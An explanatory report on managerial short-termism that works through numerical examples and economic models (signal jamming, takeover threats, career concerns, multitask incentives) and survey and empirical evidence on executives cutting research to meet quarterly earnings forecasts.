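# Managerial Short-Termism: How Evaluation Horizons Shape the Work of Managers, Fund Managers and AI Assistants

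## What short-termism means when work is delegated

Short-termism is the practice of favouring early results over later ones that are worth more. The term is mostly applied to listed companies, where executives make decisions for shareholders who rarely meet them, and to fund managers, who invest other people's savings. Laverty (1996), in *Economic "short-termism"*, traced the debate at the time to the complaint that American firms were losing to overseas competitors because their managers could not or would not invest for the long run.

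The same problem can arise wherever people delegate work. Economists call whoever wants the work done the *principal* and whoever does it the *agent*. Shareholders are principals to a chief executive, savers to a fund manager, and users to an AI assistant. Principals seldom see the full results in time to reward them, so they rely on a *near-term signal*, a measure available soon after the agent acts, such as a quarter's profit, a year's investment return or a user's rating of an answer. The agent's *incentive horizon* is how far ahead results can lie and still affect the agent's reward. Short-termism is an example of what Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, called "agency costs". These are the losses principals bear because agents have interests of their own, including spending on supervision.

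### One decision about research

Suppose the chief executive of a company with 20 million shares, trading at $50 each, must decide whether to fund a research project that costs $10 million this year and will bring in $22 million in year five. Money that arrives in five years is worth less than money today, which could earn a return in the meantime. If shareholders can earn 8% a year on investments of similar risk, the $22 million has a *present value* of about $15 million, because $15 million invested now at 8% would grow to $22 million by then. The project therefore adds $5 million to the company's value, or 25 cents a share.

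This year's accounts would look worse for it. American accounting rules make companies subtract research spending from profit at once, as Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, explains, whereas the price of a factory comes off gradually over the factory's life. The whole $10 million falls on this year's profit, and the $22 million does nothing for it. Analysts expect a profit of $100 million. Without the project the company will report $104 million, a small beat; with it, $94 million, a miss. (Tax would narrow the gap and still leave a miss.)

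Suppose the chief executive owns 200,000 shares and plans to sell them just after the results come out, and a miss would lower the share price by 4%. Funding the project would then cost her $400,000. If the company had locked up the same shares until year six, the price would have recovered long before she could sell, and her part of the project's gain would be worth about $50,000 in today's money. Only her incentive horizon differs between the two cases. If she can sell right after the results, she cancels the project, and in some formal models she does so even though investors expect it and allow for it.

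### The definition

Short-termism, in the strict sense, means that an agent picks an action worth less to the principal in the long run because the action improves a near-term signal that the agent's reward depends on. Here, the principal loses $5 million, while the signal improves from a $6 million miss to a $4 million beat. The long-run loss, the improved signal and the reward tied to it must all be present.

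Other definitions are less specific about the mechanism. In *Corporate Short-Termism*, a review of the research, Wiersema, Koo and colleagues (2025) define short-termism as "a managerial preference for the short term that undermines a firm's long-term interests". This definition includes the loss to the firm but doesn't specify where the preference comes from. They report that scholars have not agreed on the causes or effects of short-termism because it is difficult to measure.

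To count as short-termism, the loss must also fall on the principal. Critics of stock markets often use the word for harm to customers, workers or the environment instead. In Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?*, the law professor Mark Roe complains that people use the one word for separate problems. A company can pollute a river profitably for fifty years without its shareholders losing anything, and a longer incentive horizon for its chief executive would not stop the pollution.

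### Four things that look the same from outside

When a company drops a research project and its profit rises, at least four reasons unrelated to short-termism could explain it.

The owner may want money soon. A family that owns a whole company and needs cash might require a return of at least 20% a year. At that rate the $22 million is worth only $8.8 million now, less than the project costs, so an executive who cancels it is doing the job properly. (The project breaks even at about 17%.) Impatience is a weaker justification when shares are listed, because a shareholder who needs cash can sell, and if the price already reflects the project, she receives her part of its value without waiting. That condition matters because investors who plan to sell soon care about the price on the day they sell. *The short-termism trap* (Dow, Han and Sangiorgi, 2024) describes companies under pressure from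 such investors to favour immediate gains. For a listed company, it is best to treat all the shareholders together as the principal and to define the loss as a loss in the company's total value.

A high cost of capital has the same effect on the calculation. If investors demand 20% from a young drug company because it may well fail, its managers should turn down projects that a utility would accept. There is reason to suspect short-termism when managers demand more from a project than investors demand from the company. Sampson and Shi (2018), in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, cite a 1995 survey in which chief executives of large American firms reported an average discount rate of 12.2%, well above the average return to shareholders. At that rate, the research project would still be worth funding, with a value of $12.4 million. A project that brought in $17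 million in year five would not, although at 8% it is worth $11.6 million against a cost of $10 million.

A firm may also be unable to pay for a project. If the company has $6 million in the bank and no lender will help, the project's value in year five is irrelevant. Sampson and Shi describe research on cable television operators in which those with more financial slack were more likely to make investments with long paybacks. But a firm can cause its own cash shortage, so even when a shortage explains a cut, one still has to ask what caused the shortage. Sampson and Shi also cite a finding that firms which bought back their own shares to lift earnings per share cut jobs, capital spending and research in the following year.

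The last decision that can look like short-termism is closing a bad project. Suppose the company has spent $4 million of the $10 million when a failed trial cuts the present value of the returns to $5 million. Finishing would cost another $6 million for something worth $5 million, and the $4 million is gone either way. Closing the project is therefore right, even though it also raises this year's profit. *Short-Termism Revisited*, an analysis by the professional body for investment analysts, the CFA Institute, is otherwise severe on companies that underinvest, but it accepts that an acquisition or a share buyback may at times be the best use of investors' money.

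### Harder cases

Suppose the chief executive cancels the project, the share price jumps, and five years later a rival's near-identical project fails. Neither event shows that she was right. Investors were reacting to the $104 million, and a project with an expected return of $22 million might have had an even chance of returning $44 million or nothing, in which case it would fail half the time. Her decision should be judged by what she could have known when she made it. If she had laboratory results that cut the chance of success to one in ten, the project was worth about $3 million and cancelling it was correct, even if the rival's project had gone on to succeed. It follows that a chief executive who cancels a bad project purely to protect her bonus has not committed short-termism, because the shareholders have lost nothing, though her board still has reason to worry about the next project.

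The opposite case is an executive who wants to spend $10 million on a laboratory that will bring in $9 million in year five, a present value of about $6 million, and who defends it as long-term thinking. The payoff is distant, but it is too small, and shareholders lose $4 million. Terry builds his model on managers of this kind, who spend too much on research because it brings them prestige and a larger empire. Funding the laboratory is an agency cost but not short-termism, since it makes the early signal worse. Cancelling it benefits shareholders even if the motive is to hit a profit target, which is one reason some economists think short-term pressure can help shareholders.

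The agent who sincerely misjudges the future is the hardest of the three cases. Suppose the chief executive honestly believes that the project will bring in $12 million rather than $22 million, so that it is worth about $8 million and not worth funding. In Morningstar's *Damages of the short-term mindset*, Yvan Allaire, who heads a governance institute in Montreal, restricts short-termism to a "conscious decision" by managers who know that they may be harming the company. His definition excludes her choice. Under the definition used here, she made an ordinary mistake if she would have made the same choice with a reward that depended on nothing before year six. If she would instead have looked harder at the forecast, or believed the scientists, then the reward distorted her judgement and the choice counts as short-termism, however sincere she was. In a passage that Sampson and Shi quote, Daniel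 Vasella, who ran the drug company Novartis, wrote that executives can fall under the domination of "making the quarter" without noticing. His account is more plausible than a definition that requires managers to know they may be doing harm, but it is much harder to check.

Firms can undervalue the future without anyone acting out of self-interest. *Managerial myopia or systemic short‐termism?* (Laverty, 2004) uses a survey to argue that culture, processes and routines help explain why firms neglect the long term. *Exploring the debate on short‐termism* (Marginson and McAulay, 2008) found support in a telecommunications company for individual and organisational causes alongside stock markets and performance measures. A planning department that applies an old 15% hurdle rate out of habit can cost shareholders as much as a greedy executive can. Such a habit falls outside the definition, and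 changing the chief executive's pay may do nothing about it.

### Reports, forecasts, share pay and funds

*Quarterly reports* are the signal in most of this literature. American listed companies have had to file them, on Form 10-Q, since 1970, and before that they reported half-yearly, according to Cohen, Downes and colleagues (2026) in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*. European Union law requires only half-yearly and annual reports. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, proposed to let companies choose half-yearly filing. The change was still a proposal in late November, when the law firm A&O Shearman reviewed the regulator's plans in *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026).

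*Analysts' forecasts* set a profit target that a company either meets or misses. Analysts at banks and brokers publish estimates of each company's profit, the financial press reports the consensus, and investors compare the result with it on the day the company reports. Terry measures the gap as the reported profit minus the median forecast, divided by the company's assets so that large and small firms are comparable.

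Most senior executives of listed companies receive part of their pay in *shares* or *options*, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price and so gain value as the share price rises. An executive owns the award outright only when it *vests*, usually three to five years after the board grants it, and may normally sell from then on. *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements*, in the National Law Review, describes rules the SEC proposed in November 2026 that would make companies report pay granted during the year and pay earned in separate tables, with pay earned including the value of shares as they vest.

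Researchers long measured share pay by the dollars an executive gains when the share price rises by 1%, which is $100,000 for the chief executive in the example. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2013), in *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia*, point out that this is the wrong measure for studying short-termism. The figure is $100,000 whether she can sell next month or in six years, but being able to sell next month tempts her to cancel the project, while having to wait six years rewards her for funding it.

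A chain of other agents often separates executives from the savers whose money they manage. Sampson and Shi cite figures showing that direct holdings in the United States fell from 92% of shares in 1950 to 32% in 2006, with large financial institutions holding the rest. A saver now typically hires a fund, or has a pension scheme hire one for her, and the fund's manager judges the companies it owns. The fund manager's near-term signal is recent returns, while the executive's is profit and share price. The CFA Institute's *Short-Termism* (2019) describes how investors under pressure for early results focus on quarterly earnings, and how companies respond by cutting research or passing up good investments. An executive may therefore work to a horizon of months on behalf of a saver who will not touch the money for thirty years.

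### Why the cause is hard to prove

The research project is a clear example because its $15 million figure is given. Nobody outside the company has that figure, and once the chief executive cancels the project, nobody will ever have it. Outsiders see research spending fall and profit come in just above the forecast, but they would see the same thing if the owner were impatient, capital were expensive, cash were short or the project were bad.

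Researchers therefore compare groups of companies, but the groups tend to differ in other ways besides how tempted their managers are to favor the short term. Terry finds that firms which just meet analysts' forecasts have slower growth in research, and afterwards in patents, than firms which just miss. He says the comparison is not causal evidence. In his model, companies with stronger businesses can more easily absorb a last-minute cut, so they are overrepresented among those that just meet forecasts. A similar doubt applies to the finding, from the McKinsey Global Institute and FCLT Global, that companies with a long-term mindset have outperformed their peers since 2001. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, calls the result useful but says it raises further questions. One is surely whether those companies succeeded because they were patient or could be patient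 because they were already successful.

National figures also do not show whether research spending would have been higher if executives had worked to longer horizons. Sampson and Shi report that the average holding period for a share fell from seven years in 1940 to under one year by 2000, which sounds like impatience, but also that American research spending rose from about $31 billion in 1980 to $297 billion in 2013.

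The effects of executive pay are hard to isolate because boards choose the contracts. If chief executives who sell many shares also cut research, Edmans and colleagues note, the reason could be private bad news about the company, which would lead an executive to do both without either causing the other. The vesting date could also mislead, because a board that expected few good new projects in a given year might have scheduled shares to vest then. The researchers' ideal experiment would force a chief executive to sell shares for reasons unrelated to the company, and warn her well in advance so that the coming sale could affect her decisions. Nobody can run that experiment on real companies, so they instead count the shares due to vest in a given year under grants the board made several years earlier. They reason that the board could hardly have known so far ahead which projects would be available.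 They concede that this reduces the problem without removing it, and they decline to make strong causal claims.

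## Why managers boost near-term results even when investors expect it

Investors know that managers are tempted to flatter their results. If a company forecasts a profit of $100 million and reports $104 million, a shareholder can guess that somebody postponed or cancelled some spending, and can discount the figure. This gives economists a reason to doubt that short-termism could last, because if investors allow for the inflated profit, the share price doesn't rise and the chief executive has damaged her company for nothing.

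The doubt is stronger for a listed company because, as *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out, even owners who sell soon can gain from long-term investment through the share price. Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers neglect the long run when they own few shares, when their pay rewards accounting profit, or when they misunderstand what moves share prices. On that view, boards should make managers care more about the share price.

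In the model in Stein's (1989) *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, investors are rational and value the company correctly on average. Managers still sacrifice long-run value, and they sacrifice more of it the more they care about today's share price.

### Borrowing from next year

Stein starts from a company's "natural" earnings, meaning what it would earn if its managers never tampered with the figure. Part of these earnings lasts, such as the profit from a cheaper process, and drifts up or down over the years. The rest is luck that is gone by next year, such as a cold winter for a heating company. Neither the managers nor the investors can observe the two parts separately. When profit rises by $1, investors therefore assume that some fraction of the dollar will last. Call that fraction g. If q is the variance of the yearly change in the lasting part, divided by the variance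 of the luck, then

g = √(q²/4 + q) − q/2.

The value of g is 0.2 when q is 0.05 and 0.4 when q is about 0.27. The lasting part of an extra dollar of profit should recur every year, so the dollar raises the company's market value by g/r, where r is the yearly return that shareholders require. If g is 0.4 and r is 8%, each extra dollar adds $5 to market value.

Managers can produce that extra dollar by borrowing from next year's earnings, which means skipping investments that would have returned more than r or selling assets too early. Borrowing gets more expensive as it grows, because managers give up the weakest investments first and then better ones. Outsiders cannot see how much they borrow. In one of Stein's examples, a firm hires extra staff to look after clients, which builds loyalty for years but appears in the accounts as an operating cost. In another, a firm sets a low price to win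 customers who will later find it troublesome to switch, but investors see only a thin margin.

Each manager in the model sells a fraction of her shares at this year's price and keeps the rest. Stein leaves the reason open. A takeover might force the sale, the company might need to issue new shares, or the board might link her pay to the share price.

### A simplified version with numbers

The version below simplifies Stein's model, keeping its logic and dropping most of the year-by-year accounting. A manager chooses b, the earnings she borrows from the future, in millions of dollars. She puts a weight α on today's market value and 1 − α on long-run value. Each $1 million she borrows raises today's market value by k, and the borrowing destroys cb²/2 of long-run value, where c sets how quickly the cost rises. She maximises

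αkb − (1 − α)cb²/2.

One more million is worth αk to her today, however much she has already borrowed. It costs her (1 − α)cb, which grows with b. She stops where the two are equal:

b* = αk / ((1 − α)c).

With k = 5 and c = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Weight on today's price (α) | Earnings borrowed (b*), $ million | Long-run value lost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 1.56 |
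| 0.4 | 6.67 | 11.11 |

Doubling the weight on today's price from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the loss by five.

Suppose natural earnings are $100 million and α is 0.2. The company reports $102.5 million. Investors can do the same algebra, so they subtract $2.5 million and value the company on $100 million, which means the borrowing has not inflated the price. They also know that the company has given up some good investments, so they value it at $1.56 million less than if it had kept them.

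If the manager stops borrowing, she reports $100 million. Investors cannot see that she has stopped, so they still subtract $2.5 million and conclude that natural earnings were $97.5 million. Market value falls by $12.5 million, which at a weight of 0.2 lowers her payoff by $2.5 million. She preserves $1.56 million of long-run value, which at a weight of 0.8 raises her payoff by only $1.25 million. She is worse off, so she goes back to borrowing.

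Even if investors trusted her and subtracted nothing, borrowing $2.5 million would still raise the price by $12.5 million. The model's central point is that the formula for b* does not include investors' expectations. Their allowance takes a fixed amount off the price and leaves the reward for borrowing another dollar unchanged. Stein compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain if neither did. Economists call this behaviour *signal jamming*: taking costly action to improve a signal even though observers expect it and allow for it.

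Over several years, the borrowing even lowers the reported figure it was meant to raise. To borrow $2.5 million this year, the company gives up about $4.4 million next year (the $2.5 million plus the $1.56 million loss, with 8% added). It reports $102.5 million in the first year. In every later year it borrows $2.5 million and repays $4.4 million, so it reports about $98.1 million on average. At an 8% discount rate, investors value that stream at about $1,226 million, against $1,250 million for a company that never borrows.

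The model explains the direction of the distortion much better than its size. In Stein's own equation, the last dollar a manager borrows costs the company

(1 + r)/(1 − α) × (1 + αg/r)

next year. With the numbers above that is $2.70, and in the simplified version it is $2.43. Such a manager would refuse an investment that doubled the company's money in a year. To get the 12.2% average discount rate from the survey that Sampson and Shi cite out of Stein's equation, α would have to be about 0.006. The survey answers probably describe projects that go through formal approval, which are easier to see than a thinner client-service team. Even so, real managers either care far less about today's price than the example assumes or have far less room to borrow unseen.

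### What has to stay hidden

The result depends on investors being unable to see the borrowing. If they could see b, they would ignore the borrowed earnings and deduct the lost value, so today's price would fall by cb²/2 as well. The manager would then do best to borrow nothing, whatever her α. Stein therefore expects managers to cut things like client service rather than new factories, which show up plainly in the accounts. Research falls in between. Companies report it on its own line, so investors who look there can add it back to profit, but they can't tell from that line whether a cancelled project was a good one.

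The pressure should also be weaker where current profit is a poor guide to future profit. At a young company with q at 0.05, an extra dollar of profit adds only $2.50 to market value, so in the simplified version, with α still at 0.2, the manager borrows 1.25 and destroys 0.39. Jensen had cited companies like Genentech, which had high share prices while they invested heavily and lost money, as evidence that stock markets don't discourage long-term investment. In reply, Stein repeats a money manager's joke that analysts of high-tech start-ups "don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." He argues that a mature company may be under much more pressure, because investors do use its profit to predict the future.

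He makes a similar reply to an argument about share prices. McConnell and Muscarella found in 1985 that share prices outside the oil industry rise when companies announce more investment, and Jensen inferred that managers had no reason to hold back. But if managers demand too high a return, they approve only excellent projects, and news of one should raise the price even more. We would therefore expect prices to rise whether or not companies invest too little.

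The theory is hard to refute, as Stein admits, because the investments most at risk are the ones that accounting data miss. Researchers need an indirect measure of α, and Edmans and colleagues try using vesting dates. Stein's own evidence on α is thin. He cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies in which the Americans ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and the Japanese ranked it last. He links the difference to the weaker threat of hostile takeover in Japan, but a ranking of stated aims doesn't show what either group invested.

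He also describes Analog Devices, a chip maker that set up a subsidiary in 1980 to finance small technology firms. By the end of 1984 the subsidiary had put more than $28 million into over a dozen of them. Analog's profit did not include these firms' losses until accounting standards changed in 1985, and over the next three years the losses averaged 18% of profit. The subsidiary's investment fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while Analog's in-house research kept growing. The timing fits the theory, but the way Analog reported the losses fits it less well. Analog listed them separately, so investors could have allowed for them exactly, and in the model managers have no reason to cut a cost that investors can see.

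### The threat of a takeover

In *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988), the problem arises because managers know more than shareholders about what the company is worth. Suppose its shares are worth $50, but a weak quarter that the managers know is temporary lowers the price to $40. If a well-informed buyer offers $44, shareholders who believe the shares are worth $40 accept and lose $6 a share.

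The managers could prevent this by propping up the quarter's profit, at a cost of, say, $1 a share in long-run value. If the chance of such a bid is one in four, this saves shareholders $1.50 a share on average, which is more than it costs them. If the chance is one in ten, it saves them only 60 cents, and they lose money overall. Managers who expect a buyer to fire them may prop up the profit in either case. In Stein's analysis, the size of the problem therefore depends on how much managers want to keep control, what shareholders believe, and how much inside information the bidders have.

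If shareholders knew the shares were worth $50, they would turn down a $44 offer and a bad quarter would do no harm. The theory also predicts that protecting managers from takeovers will lengthen their horizons. *Shark Repellents and Managerial Myopia* turns this into a testable prediction that companies will spend more on research after adopting takeover defences. It describes the earlier evidence that takeovers cause short-termism as largely anecdotal.

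In the 1989 signal-jamming model, every manager borrows the same amount from future earnings, so investors learn nothing from the borrowing. But in the takeover model, the managers of good companies boost earnings to set themselves apart from average ones, so the boost can inform shareholders. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* (Aghamolla, Fang and Fu, 2026) presents a related model for companies whose share price has just fallen. Their managers know whether the trouble is temporary. If it is, they cut research to lift earnings. Managers whose companies have suffered lasting damage don't copy them because they would lose too much by making the same cut.

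In 2003, American regulators began investigating several fund families for illegal trading. Savers pulled their money out, and the funds had to sell shares, which lowered prices for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a company's stock held by the implicated funds was associated with a 16.4-percentage-point rise in the likelihood that the company met or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts by cutting research. The average likelihood across the sample was 11.2%.

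Among the companies most exposed to those funds, the ones that made these research cuts had better returns, both when they announced their results and over the next twelve quarters, than comparable companies that were more likely to be in lasting trouble. This supports the idea that the cuts were an honest signal. It does not show that the research was worth cutting, and Aghamolla and colleagues say that these companies invested less than they would have if they had not needed to send a signal.

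### Building a reputation

A manager can also have a reason to hurry even if she doesn't care about the share price, because employers judge her ability by results. In the model of Narayanan (1985), employers see profits but don't see which projects a manager passed over. Suppose a chief executive can fund a quick project that will show a profit in year one or a more valuable one that will show a profit in year five. If a success earns her a raise of $200,000 a year, the quick project brings the raise four years earlier, which adds $800,000 to her pay.

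If employers could see both options, they could credit the manager immediately for choosing the better one, and she would have no reason to favor quick results. Narayanan finds that the temptation is weaker for experienced managers, for those on long contracts and in riskier firms. This makes sense if the temptation comes from reputation, because one more good year does little to change opinions of a veteran, a long contract delays the next pay negotiation, and a good year in a risky business may only be luck. Paying managers entirely in shares can create a different problem. In a later model, presented in *Form of Compensation and Managerial Decision Horizon* (1996), Narayanan found that managers on all-cash pay invest too little in the long term and those on all-stock pay invest too much, while a mix of cash and restricted stock can lead them to invest the right amount.

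Bengt Holmstrom's theory of *career concerns* covers reputation more generally. It first appeared in a 1982 essay, from which Stein took part of his method, and later as a journal article, *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). At the start, neither the manager nor her employers know her ability. Each year's output is the sum of her ability, her effort and luck, and employers base her next wage on their latest estimate of her ability. If she works harder, output rises, and employers attribute part of the rise to ability. They expect the extra effort and allow for it, but she still has to make it, because otherwise she would look less able than she is.

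The logic is the same as in signal jamming, except that working harder usually helps the company, while borrowing from next year's earnings harms it. Career concerns can therefore solve a problem as well as cause one. According to the article, the outcome depends on how closely the actions that raise a manager's value to employers match those that earn the company money. The two differ when, for instance, a fast-growing division impresses recruiters more than a slow research programme that would earn more.

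The theory applies only if employers are unsure of the manager's ability. If they already knew it, a good year would not change their estimate, and she would gain nothing by trying to impress them. The motive should also fade as results accumulate. Suppose employers are initially as uncertain about her ability as they are about one year's luck. An extra dollar of output in her first year then raises their estimate of her ability by 50 cents. Once they have nine years of results, an extra dollar in any one year raises it by 10 cents. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects mathematical errors in the 1999 article and states the assumptions it needs, and the results stay qualitatively the same.

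Self-interest doesn't always push managers towards quick results. *Short-termism, Managerial Talent, and Firm Value* (Thakor, 2020) presents a model in which managers prefer long projects because they can extract more from the firm that way, and short horizons are best for some companies.

### Rewarding the part that can be measured

The theories so far assume that investors or employers draw conclusions from a profit figure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) assumes only that an agent has more than one thing to do. In its example, a school pays teachers according to test scores, so they spend more time drilling the basic skills in the test and less on work that no test measures, such as encouraging curiosity.

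Holmstrom and Milgrom derive how strongly the school should reward scores. Let B₁ be the value of a little more drilling, B₂ the value of a little more of the other work, and d the amount of other work that each extra unit of drilling pushes out. If scores measure drilling perfectly, or if teachers don't mind risk, the best reward per unit of drilling is

B₁ − d × B₂.

Suppose an hour of drilling is worth $10 and an hour of other work $20. If each extra hour of drilling displaces a quarter of an hour of other work, the school should pay $5 for it, the $10 of drilling minus $5 of lost work. If it displaces 0.6 of an hour, the same calculation gives minus $2. The school should then pay nothing for good scores, because it could hardly charge teachers for them when teachers could lower the scores without losing anything. A positive reward should be smaller if scores are noisy and teachers dislike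 risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time, which is easy to measure, and to work carefully, which isn't. They assume that a careless job is worth nothing, however punctual, and that the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides it between speed and care. On a fixed wage, he divides it as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his effort into speed.

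The case for weak incentives needs two premises to hold. The first is that the tasks compete for the same attention. If drilling made the other work easier, so that d was −1/4, the school should pay $15 for an hour of drilling, more than the drilling itself is worth. The second is that people do some of the unmeasured work without a bonus. A builder who worked only when it earned him more would do nothing on a fixed wage.

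This argument predicts short-termism when the results that are hard to measure also arrive late, as they do in research or machine maintenance, though the argument itself doesn't depend on timing. In a version closer to that case, a worker uses an asset to produce output. The output is easy to measure, but the change in the asset's value is not. If an employer owns the asset, the best contract pays a fixed wage, because a bonus for output would lead the worker to run the asset down. If the worker owns it, he bears the loss from neglecting it, so the contract can strongly reward output. Without that reward, he might even spend too much time looking after the asset.

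Holmstrom and Milgrom find this pattern in fast food. Firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept what was left, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. The comparison fits the theory, although people who buy a franchise may differ in other ways from those who take a salary.

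They also suggest dividing the work, so that one employee does everything that is easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another does the rest, with weak ones. They concede that the model exaggerates how freely an employer can do this, since the same employee often determines both output and quality. A chief executive is an extreme case, because the same decision raises this year's profit to $104 million and cancels the research project. Her board can weaken the reward for this year's profit. It can also follow Laffont and Tirole, whose work Stein describes, and keep managers as part-owners for several years, until their investments show up in earnings.

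## Quarterly earnings targets

When a listed company reports its results, investors look first at *earnings per share*, the profit divided by the number of shares. The company in the earlier example has 20 million shares, so a profit of $100 million comes to $5.00 a share. One cent a share is $200,000, which a chief executive could save by putting off a single research contract.

The target is usually the analysts' consensus. If five analysts forecast $4.93, $4.98, $5.00, $5.04 and $5.12, the consensus is the middle forecast, $5.00. Companies often help to set it by issuing *guidance*, an estimate of their own coming results, so an executive may be struggling to reach a figure that she suggested herself. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed finance executives and found that about four in five companies gave at least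 a little guidance.

In the same survey, 85% of executives called profit in the same quarter a year earlier an important benchmark, compared with 74% for the analyst consensus. Executives said they could guide analysts but could hardly change last year's figure once they had filed it. Among companies covered by more than five analysts, 82% called the consensus important.

### The cost of missing by a cent

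Investors assume that almost any company can find an extra cent of earnings. If a company reports $4.99 a share against a forecast of $5.00, they suspect that it has hidden problems. If its managers had guided analysts to $5.00, investors may also conclude that the managers can't predict their own business. This is another case of signal jamming, but here investors' judgment worsens sharply when earnings fall just short of the forecast.

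Almeida, Fos and Kronlund (2016), in *The real effects of share repurchases*, measured how share prices reacted when companies narrowly beat or missed the earnings forecast. Over the three days around the announcement, and after controlling for the size of the surprise, companies that just beat the forecast gained 0.23% to 0.61% relative to those that met it exactly, while those that just missed it lost 0.33% to 0.43%. A fall of that size would cost the chief executive in the example about $40,000. Finance executives describe the reactions as "severe". The average reaction is milder, though a few companies' shares may have fallen much further.

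Executives' pay and jobs are also at stake. Terry finds that chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies just meet the forecast earn 3.6% more than those whose companies just miss it, and are 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave in the following year. The average chance of leaving is 12.3%.

### What finance executives say they would do

Graham and colleagues emailed their survey to 3,174 members of an organisation of financial executives, and 267 replied. They also left paper copies on chairs at a New York conference in November 2003, where 134 people filled one in. Overall, about one in ten of those approached answered. Most of the analysis covers 312 listed companies, and the researchers interviewed another 20 executives at length.

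About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet a target. In the working-paper version, Graham and colleagues report that 55% would avoid starting a very valuable project if it meant missing the consensus forecast. Terry, citing the same survey, puts the share at almost half. To make profits smoother from one period to the next, 78% would give up some long-run value.

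People rarely make up discreditable things about themselves, so these answers deserve some weight. The researchers had worried that executives would hide such behaviour, but found them "remarkably candid". They also found no important differences in the answers of executives who replied late or gave their company's name, though this is only slight reassurance about the nine in ten who didn't reply.

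The answers are a less reliable guide to how much value companies lose. Executives described small or moderate sacrifices, and being willing to make one does not mean making it every quarter. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012), a survey of 169 finance chiefs of listed companies, put the share of firms that manage earnings at about 20%. The executives surveyed in 2003 also said they would rather change business decisions than make accounting adjustments that the rules allow. But this was two years after accounting fraud brought down the energy company Enron, when cutting research was much easier to admit than adjusting the accounts.

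They may have played down their own rewards too. Only 40% agreed that meeting benchmarks helps employees earn bonuses, while 82% cited the share price. Yet *Bonus-Driven Repurchases*, a study of contracts that tie chief executives' bonuses to earnings per share, found that companies about to fall just short of the bonus threshold bought back shares in 75% of cases. The buybacks raised these bonuses by 34% on average.

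Most executives who would sacrifice value thought this was justified because missing a target causes turmoil in the markets. Whether they are right depends on how long the turmoil lasts. If the share price would recover within months, shareholders as a group gain nothing from sacrificing a good project to avoid the miss. If a miss would make it harder to borrow or keep good staff in the long term, a small sacrifice could be in shareholders' interest, and would then fall outside this report's definition of short-termism.

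### The missing near-misses

If executives act on these intentions, unusually few companies should narrowly miss the forecast. Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, examined 27,274 annual results of American companies from 1990 to 2019. In about 6% of these results, profit beat the forecast by no more than 0.05% of the company's assets, and in fewer than 2% it fell short by no more than that. If companies did not steer their results, the two shares should be nearly equal. Economists call the excess of results just above the forecast *bunching*.

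The bunching of reported earnings at or just above analysts' forecasts strongly suggests that executives care about meeting those forecasts, but it is only weak evidence that they harm their companies to do so. They could instead persuade analysts to lower a forecast from $5.02 to $5.00, or assume that slightly more customers will pay their bills, without cutting any research.

*Real earnings management* is the costly practice of raising reported profit by changing business decisions, not by accounting choices alone. Sugata Roychowdhury introduced the standard way to look for it in his 2006 article *Earnings Management through Real Activities Manipulation*. He used a company's sales to predict its normal operating cash flow, production costs and discretionary spending, based on other companies in the same industry and year. The gap between each prediction and the actual figure is the "abnormal"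 part, and each of the three gaps picks up a different method of raising profit.

Discounts and easy credit near the year's end bring in extra sales, but less cash for each dollar of sales. Cuts to advertising or research leave discretionary spending abnormally low. Overproduction raises profit in a less obvious way. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million and sells 100,000 units. If it makes 100,000, each carries $100 of fixed cost, and the whole $10 million comes off this year's profit. If it makes 125,000, each carries only $80, so the units sold take $8 million off profit and the other $2 million is recorded as part of the value of unsold stock. Profit rises by $2 million, although the company has gained only 25,000 extra units that it may struggle to sell. Its production costs also look abnormally high for its sales.

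Roychowdhury found all three patterns among companies that reported profits just above zero, but his evidence for companies that just met analysts' forecasts was less robust. The method also relies on the prediction being right. A company that barely breaks even is often in trouble, so it might discount its goods and cut its advertising even if it had no target in mind.

### Just above and just below the forecast

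Terry compares companies that just met the forecast with companies that just missed it, so he does not have to predict what is normal. His data cover about 11,000 annual results from some 1,500 American companies between 1990 and 2018. Since research takes time to cut, he uses the forecasts analysts made at the start of the year.

Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast. A broader category, which includes advertising and most office costs, grew 3.5 points less. Spending on buildings and equipment grew 2 points less, but that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is roughly what one would expect if managers were trying to raise this year's profit, because research and advertising are deducted from profit immediately, while the cost of a factory is spread over several years.

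Terry doubts that companies simply relabelled research as something else, because most of the alternative labels would also reduce profit. He also looks at patents, which companies can't relabel. Over the next four years, growth in the number of patents was 23% lower at companies that just met the forecast. Executives can also cut research spending quickly, because much of it doesn't go on staff. In 2008, materials, equipment and facilities made up about 40% of American companies' research budgets.

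### Companies choose their side of the line

Comparing cases on either side of a cutoff usually relies on chance deciding who lands where. If a scholarship goes to everyone who scores 60 in an exam, the students who scored 59 and 60 are much alike, because nobody can aim that precisely. But bunching shows that executives can steer profit over the line, and companies that do so may differ from those that don't. For example, a well-run company might keep its research budget tight and also forecast its profit accurately. It would then often land just above the line with low research growth, without having sacrificed anything to get there.

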